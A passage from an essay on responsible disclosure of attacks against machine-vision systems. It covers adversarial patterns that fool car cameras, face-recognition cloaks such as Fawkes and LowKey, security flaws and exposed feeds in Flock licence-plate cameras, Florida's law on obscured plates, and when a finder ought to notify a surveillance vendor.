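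The team can greatly reduce that work by sending makers the pattern and the 100 photographs. A maker could run the photographs through its own network in perhaps a day, and arrange a road test only if the network missed the van. The total would fall from 120 working weeks to about 12, plus the road tests. That seems a reasonable amount of work to find four cars that might drive into a parked van, although a maker whose network passes the quick test still can't be certain that the car is safe.

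Alternatively, the team could rent three cars and test them itself. If each has the same one-in-15 chance of being vulnerable, the team has about a 19% chance of finding at least one that is. A success would be valuable because the maker could hardly dismiss it as a laboratory result. If all three attacks failed, the team would still know little about the other makers, so testing a few cars is a useful addition to a general warning but a poor substitute for one.

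The team could ask CERT/CC to pass on the warning, or go through an industry group that shares security information among carmakers, instead of finding 60 addresses itself. It should set a fixed publication date, because most recipients will have nothing to fix and some will never answer. On that date, it can publish the method and the success rate but hold back the print-ready pattern if a maker is still testing.

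All this would be excessive for a slightly better version of an attack that carmakers can already read about. The team can then tell the publisher and go ahead with the paper, because carmakers have already had the main warning. A general warning is worthwhile when the pattern adds something new, such as working on many different detectors or needing only an ordinary printer.

If one maker replies that its own network also misses the van, the team can handle that part of the finding as an ordinary case of coordinated disclosure, because it now involves an identifiable product, a company that can reproduce the failure, and possibly a fix. The team doesn't need to delay the whole paper, provided that it leaves out the maker's name and the print-ready pattern while the maker works on a remedy.

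## Do the norms hold when the attack protects people from surveillance?

Coordinated disclosure assumes that making an operator's system more secure generally protects the public too. For example, a carmaker that learns its camera misses a parked van can make the road safer for everybody, including people who never hear about the flaw. The assumption is much weaker when the system is a police camera that the public never agreed to and the attack lets people avoid recognition, because a fix then protects the operator against the people the camera watches.

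### Who counts as an attacker?

Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, point out that security researchers call anyone who interferes with a system an attacker, whatever that person's aim. (One of the four authors is Schneier, who argued for full disclosure of software flaws.) Face recognition can't distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber. A photographer might alter pictures of a protest before posting them, so police software can't identify the people in them. Someone else might probe a company's face-recognition model to learn whether it was built using their photograph, and then sue. Defences against such attacks would hinder both people.

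The paper also describes a hypothetical arms race that leaves protesters under more invasive surveillance than they started with. Protesters cover their faces, and the state gets software that works on masked faces. They switch to patterned clothing, and the state finds a defence against that too. They try specially made glasses, and the state switches from recognising faces to identifying people by their irises or the way they walk.

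Albert and colleagues don't discuss embargoes, but their argument clearly implies that a finder who tells the vendor about the patterned clothing 90 days before telling the public gives the state time to prepare before most protesters have heard of the clothing. They ask vendors to refuse to strengthen systems against protesters, and such refusals would make notice less dangerous. But they also concede that voluntary rules have had limited success in stopping governments from abusing commercial spyware, so a finder can't count on a vendor to refuse.

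This case is strongest where people can't vote the cameras out. Elsewhere, the main objection is that the same method hides criminals. Suppose the police have good reason to look for one driver in 1,000, and half of those drivers would use the method, compared with one in 100 other drivers. Supporters could fairly point out that about 95% of the people using it would be innocent, and opponents that the police would lose track of half the drivers they were looking for.

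### Photo cloaks that stopped working

An evasion tool can also fail the people it is meant to protect. *Fawkes* (2020) introduced a program that slightly alters a person's photographs before they post them online. If a company trains a face-recognition model on the altered photographs, the model learns the wrong features and fails to match that person in an unaltered picture. In the paper's experiments, the program worked every time against services from Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese company Face++. People had downloaded it 500,000 times by April 2021, according to *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021).

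*LowKey* (2021) introduced a rival to Fawkes in January 2021. It objected that the Fawkes tests against commercial services had used a collection of only 50 images, and that Fawkes assumed companies train their models on each individual's pictures. It also argued for a stricter measure of success, because someone searching for a face may look through the 50 best matches. A cloak that only moves the right person from first place to tenth hasn't hidden them from that search.

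The revised version of *Ulixes* (2020), which describes another cloaking tool, summarizes the later finding that neither Fawkes nor LowKey protects a person against a collector who waits for face recognition to improve. The collector can either train a model to resist the alterations or detect which photographs have them.

The user alters a picture once, when posting it, but the collector can keep the picture and try every new model on it. If each year's models had a 30% chance of defeating a particular cloak, the chance that it had failed within five years would be about 83%. Fawkes got a major update in April 2021, but an update can't change copies already collected.

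Users also get no advisory from a vendor when the cloak fails. A company that has learned to recognise cloaked faces has no reason to tell the people in the photographs, some of whom may have posted pictures only because they trusted the cloak.

Because Fawkes was meant for hundreds of thousands of people, face-recognition companies could get it from the day of its release. Withholding private notice from them would therefore have gained its users a few months at most.

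### Security flaws in police plate cameras

Automated licence-plate readers photograph every passing car, and a network of them can show where a car has been over days or weeks. Flock Safety, the largest American vendor, claims to have more than 120,000 cameras and says they helped with over a million investigations in 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *What We Know* (2026). Dallas police credit the cameras with helping to solve 14 murders in 2026, according to Police1's *Why cities are rethinking ALPRs*. There have also been several investigations into stalking and other misconduct by police who used them. OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026) reports that one resident who blocked a camera with a sign on a rake told reporters he didn't want to pay for his own surveillance.

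Security researcher Jon Gaines bought Flock devices second-hand and emailed the company about their flaws, apparently in March 2025. That May, Flock Safety announced in its *Gunshot Detection and License Plate Reader Security Alert* (2025) that it had registered several flaws with the CVE Program. The company said that an attacker would need physical access to a device. It promised software updates but said it saw no need at the time to repair devices already in use. On 5 November, Gaines's *Examining the Security Posture of an Anti-Crime Ecosystem* (2025) described 45 vulnerabilities, 22 of which had CVE numbers. Flock Safety (2025) replied the next day that its customers didn't need to do anything.

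Castaldo (2026), Flock's security chief, accepted in *Flock Safety Cybersecurity* that the findings were "legitimate" but called them all low in severity, and said the company had already known about them and had fixed them or scheduled the work. *CVE-2025-59409* (2025), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, rates one of the flaws 7.5 out of 10, or "high". That score doesn't account for the camera being on top of a pole, so it doesn't settle the dispute.

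Better evidence came in 2026, when hackers stole a working Flock camera and copied about 1.6 million images from it, covering 21 days, according to TechRadar's *Hackers extracted a ‘near-complete copy’ of a Flock camera’s storage drive*. They found the decryption key on the device. Flock's May 2025 advisory had said that even someone holding a camera couldn't get at its footage, because the device kept data only briefly. Unless this camera was unusual, Flock had underestimated the risk. The company told reporters that taking the camera was illegal and that nobody had reported the problem through its official channels, according to Digital Trends' *Hackers tore down a Flock camera*.

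#### The exposed live feeds

Another flaw put bystanders at risk and could be exploited without physical access to a camera. 404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves* reported that at least 60 Flock cameras, of a model designed to follow people, were streaming to the open internet without a password. Strangers could watch children on a playground and download 30 days of video. Benn Jordan, a musician and YouTuber, discovered the feeds and shared the finding with Gaines.

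Castaldo blamed a mobile carrier for moving a small number of cameras onto a public network. He denied that outsiders could control the cameras, although 404 Media had reported that outsiders could change settings. Flock got the carrier to correct the network and added a login. Castaldo also complained that Jordan had told the company nothing before releasing a video in January 2026.

van Pelt, in *Trust Me, Bro*, an article on a site that campaigns against Flock, defended Jordan on the grounds that the company had neither fixed Gaines's earlier findings nor told its customers about them until November. The May advisory contradicts part of this. Posting a notice on a website isn't the same as contacting each police force, though, and van Pelt reports that Iowa's public safety department confirmed it had received no notification.

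A bad experience with a vendor can justify a short deadline, but it didn't justify giving no notice here. Flock could close the feeds with a network change and a password, and by its own account it did so quickly. We don't know whether the feeds were still open when the video came out. If they were, the video could have led more strangers to them, and not telling Flock did nothing to help the children on the playground.

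Flock's rules probably didn't encourage reports. Castaldo said Gaines's research fell outside the company's bounty programme and accused him of acquiring the camera illegally, although Flock still offered to review the findings. In *Holding Ourselves to the Highest Standard to Protect Community Data*, Castaldo (2026) invited outsiders to report flaws but reserved deeper testing for firms with insurance, a confidentiality agreement and background-checked staff. In August 2026 the company announced new ways to report vulnerabilities, according to Security Management's *Clocking Flock*.

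### Plates that people can read and software can't

Jordan had earlier demonstrated a quite different technique, which Hackaday's *A Deep Dive On Creepy Cameras* (2025) covered that September. According to Carscoops' *A Legal Plate Sticker That Fools Police AI Cameras* (2025), he altered a licence plate so that people could still read it, but the cameras' software often failed to recognise it as a plate and recorded nothing. It is unknown how often this worked, or whether he told any camera maker first.

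An altered license plate deprives the camera's owner of a record but doesn't expose anybody's data. A fix would help the police and toll collectors but not the driver.

In August 2026, security professional Bill Swearingen tested a related idea at the Def Con hacker conference by covering a whole car in a computer-generated pattern and having it driven past a Flock camera. TechSpot reported that he said the test proved the pattern was effective, but one car and one camera are weak evidence for that. Bitdefender explains that the camera also keeps recording, and that a person watching the video would still see a car. Better software could therefore find the car later, as with the cloaked photographs. Flock says it normally stores plate data for 30 days, so later software would have much less time to do this than it has with a photograph that stays online for years.

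Hiding the plate number may not hide the car, even on the day of the drive. *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a report on a 2024 company presentation showing that police can also search for decals, bumper stickers and roof racks. A driver who relied on an altered plate would have no way of knowing that the police had found the car by its roof rack.

#### What the law says about altered plates

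Obscuring a licence plate was already a traffic infraction in Florida. The Florida Legislature's *An act relating to offenses involving motor vehicles* (2025) made it a misdemeanour from 1 October 2025. The change took effect about two weeks after Hackaday's article, so it was almost certainly not a response to Jordan's demonstration. The rule forbids putting any material on a plate that interferes with the "ability to record" its details, so it applies even if people can still read the plate. A driver who knowingly breaks it can get up to 60 days in jail.

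The act also banned "license plate obscuring devices". Buying or possessing one is a misdemeanour, making or selling one is a more serious misdemeanour, and using one to help commit a crime or escape arrest is a felony. It is debatable whether a decal counts as a "manual, electronic, or mechanical device". If it does, a researcher could break the law by making one for a test, because the act has no exception for research. The act does not expressly forbid publishing a finding. The repair-rights campaigner Louis Rossmann criticised the law for criminalising tools that challenge surveillance even when nobody uses them in a crime.

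Another Florida law cleared up confusion about decorative plate frames in April 2026, according to CBS News' *Gov. DeSantis signs Florida bill*. That year, the state's transport department also gave local agencies 30 days to remove plate readers from state roads, Police1 reported.

Other states have mostly targeted "flippers", gadgets that hide or swap a plate at the push of a button. At least ten states ban them, according to Land Line's *Push a button. Hide your plate. Now states are fighting back*, and some flippers cost less than $100 online. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey reported losing about $40 million in tolls in one year to obscured or missing plates. Pennsylvania's lower house has passed a bill that would extend the state's ban to covers that look normal but defeat cameras. In Kansas, by contrast, the rule that took effect in July 2026 requires a plate to be "clearly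 visible" and "clearly legible", according to *Check your license plates* (Jacobs, 2026). A plate that people can read but software can't might comply.

Criminals can already buy plate flippers, so publishing the altered plate probably helped them less than its critics fear. But a police officer driving behind the car would notice a missing number and might not notice the alteration.

### Three rules for giving notice

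A finder could follow one of three rules: always notify the company or agency that runs the surveillance, notify it only when third parties are at risk, or never notify it. The exposed feeds and the altered plate show where these rules differ.

| Rule | Exposed live feeds | Altered plate |
|---|---|---|
| Always notify | The vendor can close the feeds before strangers hear of them | The vendor may defeat the plate before drivers hear of it |
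| Notify only if third parties are at risk | Notify, because strangers can watch bystanders | Usually no private notice, because the plate mainly affects the driver and the camera's owner |
| Never notify | The feeds stay open until the vendor learns of them some other way | Drivers get a temporary advantage, with no warning when it ends |

Always notifying the vendor treats the altered plate as a fault to repair, which settles the political question in the operator's favour. Drivers lose less from this than it might seem, because vendors would see the published videos anyway. Suppose Flock needed 60 days to retrain its software. The plate would work for 60 days after publication if Flock had no notice, and not at all if it had 90 days' private notice. Those two months would matter little to a driver who wants to avoid tracking for years, but they could be enough for somebody going to a protest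 next week.

Never notifying works badly for the exposed feeds because the people in the pictures suffer for the conduct of the company that took them. Someone who distrusts the vendor could tell the city that pays for the camera, but the city is also surveilling people.

Notifying only when third parties are at risk gives the most sensible answer in both cases, provided "at risk" has a fairly narrow meaning. Hit-and-run victims and drivers who pay more because others dodge tolls are third parties too, so if any possible misuse counted, the rule would require notice of every evasion method. A narrower test is whether the flaw exposes people who have done nothing to use it. The live feeds exposed such people, and so did the decryption key on the stolen camera, which unlocked images of about 50,200 vehicles. An altered plate that made the software record another driver's number would also require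 notice, because the police might stop the wrong person.

Under this test, the finder must still make a political judgement about the altered plate. A finder can reasonably tell Flock first if they think plate cameras save lives, or refuse if they think the cameras endanger protesters. The Manhattan Institute's *Automatic License Plate Readers* argues that the cameras reduce crime and favours having lawmakers limit abuse through audits, shorter storage and criminal penalties. Where lawmakers are doing this, the case for evasion is weaker than it is for the protesters Albert and colleagues had in mind.
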